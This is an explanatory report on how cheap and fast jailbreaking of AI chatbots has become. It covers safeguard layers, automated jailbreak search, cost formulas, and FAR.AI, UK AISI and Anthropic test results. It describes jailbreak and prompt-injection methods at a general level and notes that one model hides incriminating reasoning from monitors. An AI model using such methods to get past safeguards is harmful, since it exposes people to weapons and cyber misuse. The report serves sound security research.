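# Cheap and fast jailbreaking of AI chatbots: what it changes for misuse, and who does it

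## What a jailbreak is, and the argument that cheaper ones are dangerous

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI chatbot to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Safeguards are all the measures a developer uses to prevent harmful answers, including the model's training, filters and account bans. The word comes from smartphones, whose owners jailbreak them to remove the manufacturer's restrictions. Chatbot developers worry most about people seeking help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

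Finding a jailbreak used to take patience and ingenuity, but software can now do much of the searching. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, puts the average cost of finding a reusable jailbreak for the weakest model tested at about $58. The argument that a falling price leads to rising harm has several steps, and any of them could fail.

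### How developers protect a chatbot

Developers stack several layers of protection, because each one lets some attacks through.

The innermost layer is the model itself. In refusal training, the developer teaches the model to decline harmful requests, often by including known attacks in the training material. A jailbreak has to get the model to treat a forbidden request as an acceptable one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much this layer can vary. With the production safeguards around the model switched off, OpenAI ran prompts that attack software had written to beat its past models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% of the prompts in the most severe biology set, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 98.2%. The first figure makes GPT-5.6 Sol look weaker than it is, since the prompts were tailored to older models. When Timm and colleagues attacked GPT-5.6 Sol through its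 ordinary developer interface, none of their 1,500 candidate jailbreaks worked reliably in any domain. The two tests of GPT-5.6 Sol used different attacks, but the outer layers probably explain part of the difference in results.

The next layer is classifiers, separate models that check the user's input or the chatbot's output and block anything they flag as harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes output classifiers that reassess the answer with every token (a word or piece of a word) and can cut it off partway. Anthropic found that the first version of its classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but required 23.7% more computation and made the chatbot slightly more likely to refuse harmless questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) adds probes, which are simple classifiers that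 read the model's internal activity instead of its text. OpenAI has a similar system for higher-risk uses. If the model's internal activity looks suspicious, the system pauses the answer while a second check determines whether to block it.

When classifiers check both the question and the answer, a jailbreak must make both look innocent while keeping the answer useful to the attacker. Developers can also block some requests that are probably benign, as Anthropic says it deliberately does for cybersecurity in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An attack that pushes the boundary back a little then reaches only the requests in this "safety margin", but honest users get refused more often.

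A third layer monitors the model's chain of thought, the working that many current models write out before they answer. Timm and colleagues recommend this because the reasoning may show the model going along with a harmful request even when the visible answer is encoded or in another language. A jailbreak then has to keep the harmful purpose out of the reasoning too. It is unclear how long this layer will stay useful. OpenAI found that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and puts less incriminating information in it. OpenAI was testing for misbehaviour by the model, not by its users, but a monitor for misuse depends on the same kind of text.

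Account enforcement, which means detecting and banning accounts that send harmful or attacking requests, works on a longer timescale. OpenAI prohibits attempts to circumvent its safeguards, so even a failed jailbreak can count against a user. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarises a user's interactions to detect abuse that shows up only in aggregate. Developers can also restrict an account without banning it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that the company rates as higher risk. An attacker therefore has to avoid enforcement throughout the search for a working jailbreak, including the failed attempts. An attacker who loses an account must open another, which is harder where the developer checks identities.

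All of this assumes that the developer runs the model. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it, the developer can't monitor its use or withdraw it.

### Three things people confuse with jailbreaks

A jailbreak gets a chatbot to do something it would otherwise refuse. In a very mild case, a man asks for a glowing review of a restaurant where he has never eaten, so that he can post it as a customer. The chatbot declines, but he rewords the request a few times until it writes the review.

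The chatbot might also have written the review the first time he asked. In that case there would have been a harmful request and a harmful answer, but no jailbreak. This is not rare, even on serious subjects. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, sent Astra a set of requests that it thought a model should refuse. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9% of them, so about one in six got through. The rate depends a great deal on which requests the tester thinks a model should refuse. Timm and colleagues, for example, found that every model they tested refused almost all of their chemistry and explosives requests when asked plainly.

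He might also have asked for something no safeguard would stop, such as a cheerful paragraph about a pasta dinner, and pasted it into the review site himself. Only the use would then be harmful, not the request. Anthropic constantly faces this problem in cybersecurity, where a defender and an attacker scanning code for weaknesses may send identical requests. OpenAI describes how a patient user can also assemble a harmful project from permissible steps spread over several sessions and accounts. A filter that checks one message at a time has little evidence of harm in these cases.

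The third confusion is with prompt injection. The restaurant's owner hides a line of text in its web page that tells any AI assistant reading the page to recommend the place above all others. The victim is a tourist who asks her assistant where to eat and gets the owner's advertisement. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such attacks, defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, getting forbidden content past the model's safety training. It defines prompt injection by its mechanism, in which the attacker's text overrides instructions that the model should trust because the model fails to tell the two apart. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) adds that a jailbreaker is typically the user, whereas an indirect injection arrives in outside material such as web pages and emails. An attack can also combine the two. In *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), the attacker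 gets in through injection, and a jailbreak inside the injected text then loosens the model's restrictions.

Given these distinctions, a criminal's use of a chatbot is evidence about jailbreaks only if the chatbot would have refused the request without one.

### One-off jailbreaks, universal jailbreaks and automated search

A one-off jailbreak gets an answer to one particular request, while a universal jailbreak uses the same method to get answers to most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cyberattacks. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, define a universal jailbreak strictly, as a procedure that turns any question into an input that gets the answer an unrestricted model would give. Timm and colleagues use a looser definition that is easier to test. They call a jailbreak universal if its attack success rate, the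 share of harmful requests that get a compliant answer, is at least 75% in at least one domain, or 54 of the 72 test requests. This rate also depends on what the tester counts as compliant. Their test is fairly demanding because an answer must be actionable, stay on topic and contain enough of the harmful details on a checklist.

Universal jailbreaks worry developers more than one-off ones because a serious project involves many questions. OpenAI is less concerned about a single answer on biological weapons getting past one layer of safeguards, since it expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting. Finding a working jailbreak takes money, time and skill, and attackers lose accounts in the process. With a universal jailbreak, they only have to do this once instead of starting again for each question.

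Users wrote the first ChatGPT jailbreaks by hand and shared them online after OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) cites a public collection of these prompts from 2023 and a study of prompts in the style of "Do Anything Now", the best-known example. Researchers soon automated the work. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two main approaches: programs that search directly over strings of tokens, and language models that propose an attack and refine it based on the target's response. The title of one early paper, *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, emphasizes how few queries its method needs.

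Automated search is software that generates and tests many candidate jailbreaks with little human work. A low success rate offers little protection when attempts take so little effort. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, a hundred of them have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). The true odds are probably lower because real attempts resemble one another, and the attacker may lose an account after a hundred attempts. But a program can send a hundred prompts in minutes, while few people would write that many by hand. The simplest programs combine known ingredients at random. Others adapt to the target's replies. Timm and colleagues left adaptive programs out of their test because they were too expensive to run at scale, but expect them to do better against the best-defended models.

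### The argument in five premises

The argument that cheaper jailbreaks mean more harm needs five premises:

1. Finding a jailbreak is getting cheaper and faster.
2. That cost is what holds some would-be misusers back.
3. Such people exist, and they use jailbreaks.
4. The answers help them beyond what they could get otherwise.
5. Defenders cannot raise the cost again.

Clymer and colleagues put most of this into one calculation, designed for a developer who wants to show that a model is safe enough to release. They start with how likely a novice is to succeed after a given amount of time and how much time novices are willing to spend. Together these give the risk without the model. The model shortens the work, but evading its safeguards adds time back. Uplift is the difference between the risk with the safeguarded model and the risk without it. For a single attacker, it is how much more harm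 he can do with the model than with the other means he has.

Suppose a harmful project takes a novice 300 hours without AI and 200 hours with an unguarded model. If evading a model's safeguards takes 150 hours, the project takes 350 hours with the model, so he is better off without it. If automated search cuts the evasion to 10 hours, the project takes 210 hours, and novices who would have given up between 210 and 300 hours can now finish it.

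If premise 1 is false, the figure stays at 150 hours. There may still be a lot of misuse, but there is no reason to expect an increase from this source.

Premise 2 fails if nobody would give up between 210 and 300 hours, or if something other than time and money stops people, such as a lack of materials or laboratory skill, or fear of arrest. Faster or cheaper jailbreaks would then save existing attackers some trouble without adding new ones. The premise may also hold for some people and not others. A lone novice may give up after a weekend of refusals, while a state-backed threat actor (a group that security investigators track for hostile activity) can keep going.

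Premise 3 could fail because the feared misusers are too few to matter, in which case jailbreaks would be mostly a finding about software. It could also fail because misusers are numerous but get what they want by asking directly or by splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces. The harm would then be real, but the price of a jailbreak would have little effect on it.

Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks addresses premise 4. It first rates capability gain, meaning how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. If the gain is zero, the scoring stops there, however easy or reusable the jailbreak is. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbroken model that found it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have rated as severe. Finding it today would rate zero, because every scanner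 detects it. If most jailbroken answers add nothing to what existing tools can do, or if an open-weight model would give them anyway, making jailbreaks easier to find changes little.

Premise 5 depends on whether defenders can make the next jailbreak cost more than attackers will pay. Defences need not be perfect to do this, but they could have some effect and still fall short. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and OpenAI describes its aim for biological and chemical misuse as "meaningful friction". *The Promptware Kill Chain* predicts that any particular jailbreak will lose its effect as vendors update their models, while the underlying weakness persists. If defenders can raise the price enough, today's low prices are either temporary or the result of individual developers not having done the work. But an attacker can choose his target.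 *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of its results, argues that someone refused by one model will probably try several others. One developer's better safeguards may therefore only send him elsewhere, so the price that matters is the lowest one for jailbreaking any model capable of helping him.

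## How the cost of finding a jailbreak is measured

Most studies of jailbreaks report an attack success rate, which is a poor guide to risk because it leaves out how much effort each success took. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models asked for a defamatory article. One writes it immediately, while the other refuses nine times before complying. If the tester allows ten attempts, both models score 100%.

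The success rate also depends on how the answers are judged. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks against three small open-weight models. One attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% of the time when a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only restated the request. In another comparison, one attack led another by 32 percentage points, then trailed it by 50 after the researchers changed how many attempts each could make and how the search was organised.

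A single success rate also usually describes only one version of an attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that other versions of the same attack can succeed on requests where the best version fails. Success rates don't measure how harmful the answers are. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment.

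### The parts of search cost

*TRACE* (2026) uses the simplest method, which defines the cost per successful jailbreak as the average amount spent on each request divided by the success rate. If an attacker spends $2 per request and succeeds on a quarter of them, each success costs $8. Deciding what to count as spending is harder.

The easiest cost to count is the bill for queries, which is the price per query times the number of queries. Developers charge by the token, so long prompts and long answers cost more. Attackers pay separately for computing power only if they run models themselves, for example to write candidate jailbreaks or attack an open-weight model. For a hosted model, the price per query covers the developer's computing power.

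Hours of work may matter more than other measures of how hard a jailbreak is to find. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK's AI Security Institute, Davies gives 5 hours for a jailbreak in biology and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Both figures are for skilled work, and a beginner might need far longer or never succeed.

In a November 2026 contest run by the testing company Gray Swan, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke models' safeguards 157,308 times, or about once every 36 messages, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever broke a safeguard. If every message had the same independent chance of success, anyone who sent 25 would have had about even odds of succeeding at least once. Many of those who never succeeded may have sent only a few messages, but differences in skill probably explain part of the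 low share.

Lost accounts are the hardest part of the cost to estimate. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that a query is worse for the attacker if the system flags it, because the developer may then slow down or suspend the account. They designed attacks that sent 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, but some of these needed many more queries in total. An attacker may therefore have to pay for more queries to get fewer of them flagged.

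Menon and Cheng (2026) apply a similar idea to jailbreaks in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*. They reduce the credit for a success by up to 20%, depending on how many extra queries it took. This lowers the scores of slow attacks, but they chose the 20% figure themselves rather than basing it on a measured risk of detection.

Account bans can add to the cost of a search. If a search sends 5,000 flagged queries, the developer bans an account after every 500, and a new account costs $20, the bans add $200. All three numbers are invented, and the real cost may be lower. In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave calls account bans a weak defence because resellers make them cheap to get around.

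### How success grows with repeated tries

If a try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 100, this gives the 63% chance mentioned earlier. An attacker would need 69 tries for an even chance and 299 for a 95% chance. The first success takes 1/p tries on average, which is 100 here.

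This formula works for one request with a fixed chance of success. The success rate over a set of requests grows differently with more tries because some requests are much harder than others. Suppose half the requests in a set have a 10% chance per try and the other half have a 0.01% chance. The average chance is about 5%, so the formula predicts 99% success after 100 tries. The actual figure is about 50%, because nearly all the easy requests have succeeded and hardly any of the hard ones have. Ten times as many tries would raise it only to 55%.

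Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in data from attacks on several leading models with 159 harmful requests. The success rate for each request followed the simple formula, but the average across all requests rose much more slowly. It followed a power law, in which the negative logarithm of the average success rate shrinks in proportion to k^−b, with b fixed for a given model. Once most requests have succeeded, that quantity is close to the share that have not. If b were 0.3, an attacker would need ten times as many tries to halve it. The exception was Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model against which every request succeeded within the allowed number of tries, so no very hard requests slowed the average.

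Researchers disagree about how far the power law extends. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found that attack success grows slowly with repeated sampling alone, but that adding a strong attack can make the attacker's failure rate against a weaker model fall exponentially. They argue that this happens when the attack leaves no request almost perfectly safe. Against a stronger model, success still grew slowly even with the attack.

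Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that there is no clean power law, because the exponent drifts as the number of tries grows. He thinks the switch to exponential growth may come from small test sets. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once the others have succeeded, the average follows that request's formula. He tested up to 10,000 variations of each request, but only on open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and only with attacks that don't adapt to the model's answers.

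A success rate measured over a few tries is a risky basis for predicting what thousands of tries would achieve. The average across requests may also be misleading for an attacker whose project depends on one of the hard ones.

### FAR.AI's test of four flagship models

A universal jailbreak avoids much of this problem, since the attacker needs only one candidate that works on most requests. In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues measured how hard it was to find one for four flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

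Researchers collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, that software can combine in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random. An experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to test them, chose another 500 based on what tends to work.

The test set had 360 harmful requests, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked for specific technical information with little legitimate use, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half stated a harmful purpose openly.

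Running every candidate on every request for all four models would have taken 2.16 million prompts. Timm and colleagues instead tested in three stages and dropped weak candidates early, judging each combination of candidate, model and domain separately:

1. They tried the candidate on 8 requests from the domain and kept it if it worked on at least 4.
2. They tried it on 24 new requests and kept it if it worked on at least half.
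3. They ran it on all 72 requests and counted it as universal if it worked on at least 75%.

This still took several hundred thousand prompts, so software had to grade the answers. To check the software, people labelled 600 answers by hand. After the disagreements were reviewed, the human and software labels matched on 89.0% of the answers. The software counted 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks as successes but missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so the totals are more likely to be too low than too high.

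| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Average cost per jailbreak found | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | about $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | about $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | none found | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | none found | 0 |

A random candidate had a 6.3% chance of being universal against Grok 4.5 and a 1.8% chance against Gemini 3.1 Pro. By the repeated-tries formula, 100 random candidates would almost certainly include a universal one for Grok and would have an 84% chance of including one for Gemini.

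The expert did far better than random search, with 77% of the expert's candidates universal against Grok and 46% against Gemini. These candidates seem to have exploited the same weaknesses more effectively, since both methods did best in largely the same domains. Gleave attributes the gap to people still being better than automated search at spotting a combination that will work widely. The dollar figures cover only the random search, so they don't reflect this advantage or include the price of an expert's time.

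Biology was the exception, because none of the candidates was universal there for any of the four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore overstates the result when it describes $58 as enough for an attack on Grok that works across every domain tested. The $58 is the average cost of finding a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain.

### The cost formula

Timm and colleagues calculated the $58 and $278 figures by dividing what they spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. But an attacker may need only one, and has to make sure it works reliably, so the researchers also estimate the cost of finding a single confirmed jailbreak.

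Their imagined attacker goes through the candidates one at a time. He tries each on 8 requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half. He tests the survivors on 103 requests in all and stops at the first one that works on at least 75%. His expected cost is the product of four factors:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

**Price per attempt** is the average charge for one query, based on the tokens used and the developer's prices.

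The number of **attempts per candidate** is 8 if the candidate fails the screening and 103 if it passes. If a share s of candidates passes, the average is 8 + 95s. The 103 comes from a standard statistical calculation. With that many attempts, a jailbreak that works 85% of the time has an 80% chance of being accepted as working more than 75% of the time, and one that works only 75% of the time has a 5% chance of being wrongly accepted.

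**Candidates tried** is the number of candidates in the pool divided by the number expected to pass both tests. The expected number is the sum of each candidate's probability of passing both, because a borderline jailbreak might pass one time and fail the next.

**The correction for near-duplicates** is 1 if the successful candidates are all different, and rises as they share more techniques. Timm and colleagues reason that ten versions of one trick expose a model less than ten unrelated tricks do. This makes sense if an attacker might not know the trick, or if the developer might block it. But an attacker drawing at random from the same pool is as likely to hit one of ten near-duplicates as one of ten unrelated jailbreaks, so the correction makes the estimate too high for that attacker.

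As an example with invented numbers, suppose each attempt costs $0.02, 10% of candidates pass the screening, 20 out of 1,000 should pass both tests, and the correction is 1.5.

- Attempts per candidate: 8 + 95 × 0.10 = 17.5
- Candidates tried: 1,000 ÷ 20 = 50
- Expected cost: $0.02 × 17.5 × 50 × 1.5 = $26.25

Without the screening, the attacker would make 103 attempts on every candidate. His cost would rise to $154.50, assuming the screening had not been discarding any good candidates. Timm and colleagues find a similar effect in their data, where one confirmed cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs an estimated $206 with screening and $954 without it.

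The estimates are sensitive to such choices. When Timm and colleagues varied the size of the screening test from 1 to 30 requests, the median cost across the five domains ranged from $122 to $323 for Grok and from $285 to $979 for Gemini. The order of the models stayed the same throughout, so the ranking is much more trustworthy than any particular dollar figure.

### Why the same jailbreak can cost $24 or $206

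FAR.AI's announcement gives a much lower figure of $24 for a cyber jailbreak of Grok 4.5. Like the $58, this is an average, in this case the money spent on cyber requests divided by the number of cyber jailbreaks found. The $206 is instead the expected cost for an attacker who wants one confirmed jailbreak.

The average cost per jailbreak is lower than the cost of finding the first one because the two calculations count different things. Dividing the total cost among many jailbreaks does not explain the gap, because in a random search the average cost per jailbreak equals the expected cost of the first, as long as both calculations use the same test.

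One difference is that the imagined attacker skips the middle stage of 24 requests, so he has to make another 95 attempts before he can reject a weak candidate that passes his screening.

Borderline candidates also raise the cost of a confirmed jailbreak. FAR.AI's average counts a jailbreak in full if it worked on exactly 75% of the requests. The formula for a confirmed jailbreak marks such a candidate down slightly and gives it only a little more than a one-in-three chance of passing the 103-request test. The correction for near-duplicates raises the cost further.

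The choice of measure changes which domain looks weakest. For Grok 4.5, cyber is the cheapest domain by average cost. By the cost of one confirmed jailbreak, it is the most expensive of the four domains where the search succeeded, followed by explosives at $164, radiological and nuclear at $136, and chemical at $102. Perhaps many of the cyber jailbreaks were borderline or close copies of one another. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost of one confirmed jailbreak ranges from $307 for chemical to $581 for cyber.

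The $206 estimate is more realistic for someone who wants a reusable tool and has to check that it works. The $24 estimate better suits a tester who wants to collect as many jailbreaks as possible.

### What "more than $14,200" means

When no candidate succeeds, the formula divides by zero and can't give a cost. Timm and colleagues instead report that finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists, would cost more than about $14,200.

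The bound comes from a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If 0.3% of all possible candidates were universal, the chance of testing 1,000 and finding none would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. After 1,000 failures, one can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.3%, or 3 in 1,000. When no candidate succeeds, the formula uses 3 instead of zero as the number of successes, which gives the lowest cost consistent with the results at 95% confidence.

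The lower bound on cost therefore depends on how much FAR.AI tested. If it had tried 2,000 candidates and none had worked, the success rate would have to be below 0.15% and the bound would roughly double for the same model. The true cost might well be far above $14,200, or no candidate in the pool might ever work. Timm and colleagues give the same figure for every model and domain without a success, so readers can't use it to tell whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol.

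It is also a bound on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay less. If 0.3% of candidates are universal jailbreaks, an attacker would need 333 candidates on average to find one, but would have a 26% chance of finding one among the first 100.

### What FAR.AI's prices leave out

The estimates are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. Some of the techniques are easy to find on public forums, but the attacker would also need software to combine them and a way to grade thousands of answers. Without these, at least the first search would cost more. FAR.AI warns that its figures measure difficulty and are not market prices.

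A more skilled attacker could do better than the estimates suggest by using the adaptive attacks that FAR.AI left out. Gleave thinks that a determined expert could still jailbreak OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but would need weeks. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, three 40-hour weeks would cost $12,000 before any charges for queries. FAR.AI's lower bound is close to that amount, but it is the least that a random search would cost on average, not the cost of an expert's time.

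FAR.AI did not check whether the answers were accurate, and a detailed answer can still be wrong. An attacker who needs correct instructions might have to reject some of the jailbreaks that FAR.AI counted, which would raise the attacker's cost.

The outside experts disagreed more about the requests on chemistry and explosives, where harmful and legitimate uses overlap, but the 75% threshold limits the effect of a few badly chosen requests. All the tests used ordinary chat, so they don't show how much it costs to jailbreak a model acting as an agent and using tools over many steps.

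FAR.AI's prices apply to the models of July 2026. Gray Swan's tracker covers newer models and reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has a 1.4% chance of failing per attempt in chemistry and a 2.9% chance in biology. These figures are attack success rates for a different set of attacks, so they can't be converted into FAR.AI's dollar prices.

### Counting computation instead of dollars

A cost measured in dollars changes whenever a developer changes its prices. If Grok's price per token halved, FAR.AI's estimate would halve too, even if the safeguards stayed the same. Ehghaghi and colleagues avoid this by counting the computing operations used by the target model, any model that helps write the attack and the model that judges the answers.

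Two measures summarise the results. Compute to 50% risk is the average computation spent per request by the time an attack has succeeded on half of the requests. It is infinite if the attack never reaches 50%. Average efficiency is how much the attacker's success rate rises per unit of computation. It can distinguish between attacks that have the same compute to 50% risk. For example, two attacks against one version of the open-weight model Tulu 3 failed to reach 50%, but one was seven times as efficient as the other.

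Ehghaghi and colleagues tested three kinds of attack on ten small open-weight models, allowing up to ten queries per request. One attack filled in ready-made templates, another used a language model to revise prompts, and the most expensive used the target model's internal calculations to optimise the text.

More training did not always make a model harder to jailbreak. The template attack took 52.4 trillion operations to reach 50% risk on Tulu 3 after the model's first stage of instruction training, but only 25.7 trillion after two further stages. Training aimed specifically at safety increased the computation needed to jailbreak another model, Qwen3-4B, with templates or revised prompts, but reduced it for the optimisation attack.

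Larger models offered much more protection against attacks that needed a lot of compute than against those that needed little. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models tested, with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, the compute to 50% risk rose 20-fold for the optimisation attack but only 2.8-fold for templates. Part of this increase occurred because a larger model needs more compute to produce any answer. Success rates better indicate whether the larger model resisted more. After ten queries, the optimisation attack's rate fell from 99% on the smallest model to 73% on the largest, while the template attack's fell only from 99% to 94%.

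Attackers can also save computation by developing an attack on a small model and reusing it on a larger one. When Ehghaghi and colleagues tried this, the attack's success rate on the larger model levelled off at 15% of requests, so more computation would probably not have helped. For the safety-trained version of Qwen3-4B, the computation needed to reach 50% risk varied about fivefold by type of harm, with harassment and cybercrime at the two extremes.

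These measurements are not directly comparable with FAR.AI's. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the work needed to get answers to individual requests from models with at most 8 billion parameters, while FAR.AI looked for reusable jailbreaks of much stronger commercial systems with several layers of safeguards. Measuring computation is useful for comparing attacks on models that attackers run themselves. On a hosted model, attackers pay the developer's price per token and risk losing their accounts, regardless of how many operations each answer takes.

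## Whether jailbreaks are getting faster and cheaper

FAR.AI measured its prices over a single summer, so they can't show whether jailbreaks are getting cheaper. Measurements from different times seem to contradict one another, mostly because people don't separate three trends. Attack tools are improving, which lowers the cost of breaking any model that stays the same. The best-defended models are getting harder to break, while the easiest available model remains easy to break.

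All of these can be true at once. Suppose an expert needs 10 hours to jailbreak the best-defended model and 1 hour for the easiest. A year later, better tools have halved both times, but the developer of the best-defended model has made its new version eight times harder to break. The expert now needs 40 hours for the best-defended model and half an hour for the easiest, so someone could argue either that jailbreaking has become four times harder or that it has become twice as easy.

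### Better tools against the same model

If a model and its safeguards stay the same, the model can only get easier to jailbreak, because old attacks keep working and people keep inventing new ones.

The clearest example of better tools comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests leading models. In February 2026, its *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that automated attacks had produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers for about $330 and OpenAI's for about $210. The accounts used were exempt from bans, and the prices cover only running the finished tool, which took experts months to develop. If that development had cost $60,000 in salaries (an invented figure), the first jailbreak would have cost over $60,000 and the next one a few hundred dollars. A group that needs many jailbreaks, or sells them, can spread the development cost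 across them, while someone who needs only one would have to cover it all unless another person shares the tool.

Davies, who leads this kind of testing at UK AISI, said in his December 1, 2025 talk that his team had found more sophisticated attacks every time defenders made progress. He expects attacks to keep getting more complex wherever determined people try to break a model.

In practice, only open-weight models stay unchanged, because a developer that hosts its own model can block an attack after learning of it. For hosted models, attack tools and safeguards are both improving.

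### The best-defended models are getting harder

Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the first in about 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. The second took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published later that month, adds that both tests used requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas, and that the second model required a new universal jailbreak.

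The two times therefore measure somewhat different work, because the 7 hours included inventing an attack, while the 10 minutes were spent finding and applying someone else's. If the new jailbreak became public and the developer didn't block it, the next attacker might break the second model in minutes too. Jailbreaking stays slow only if the developer keeps blocking new attacks.

An outsider would probably need longer than 7 hours. UK AISI expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. Its testers have also sometimes had help that attackers lack. For one joint project, OpenAI gave them prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some protections so that they could test others separately. UK AISI doesn't name the two models it timed, so it is unclear how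 much such help its experts had with them.

UK AISI found little sign that greater capability alone makes models harder to jailbreak, though smarter models might be expected to recognise harmful requests more reliably. In data from a public attack competition it ran with Gray Swan, a model's score on a standard test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attacks (R² = 0.097). UK AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it can interpret a language or encoding that its monitoring model can't.

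Companies have put much of that effort into biology. Davies gives 5 hours for a biology jailbreak and 10 minutes for other harmful content on the same model. So in late 2025 an expert could still get past a well-defended model in minutes for many purposes. UK AISI gives two reasons for the gap. Some monitoring models cover only one kind of misuse, and requests are easier to block in areas with few innocent uses.

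More recent figures from developers suggest that cybersecurity jailbreaks are now getting harder as well. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says the improvement extends to longer tasks.

Anthropic reports an even larger change between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Its automated attacks, which could run for up to 400 turns, succeeded on 56.6% of offensive cyber tasks with Opus 4.8 and 5.4% with Fable 5, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had not yet seen a jailbreak of its production system succeed on more realistic ones. Outsiders paid by Anthropic to look for jailbreaks made about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreaks and only two that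 worked on a specific task, or about one per 500 hours.

Both companies chose their own tests, though, and a model trained against certain attacks tends to do well on tests that use similar ones.

### An outside test of three Claude models

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and a later version, Fable 5.1. Franco, who heads a security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from privacy violations to cyberattacks. An open-weight model without safeguards wrote the attacks without help from a human expert. Software flagged the apparent successes, then five models from different companies judged them. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of the five rated the answer harmful.

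He ran two kinds of attack in full against all three models. The table gives the combined success rates. The last row comes from adding his counts for the two attacks.

| Requests | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten categories | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Cybersecurity | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |
| Crime and economic harm | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |

The cybersecurity results support Anthropic's account, since both Fable models were much harder to break than Opus 4.8. But Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, was the easiest to break overall, and it was especially weak on crime and economic harm.

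The simpler of Franco's two attacks sends one prompt per request and doesn't adapt to the reply. It succeeded once in every 237 requests against Fable 5 and once in every 13 against Fable 5.1. The more elaborate attack's success rate rose only from 5.02% to 8.75%. Most of its successes came in the first step or two, so a longer search would have added little.

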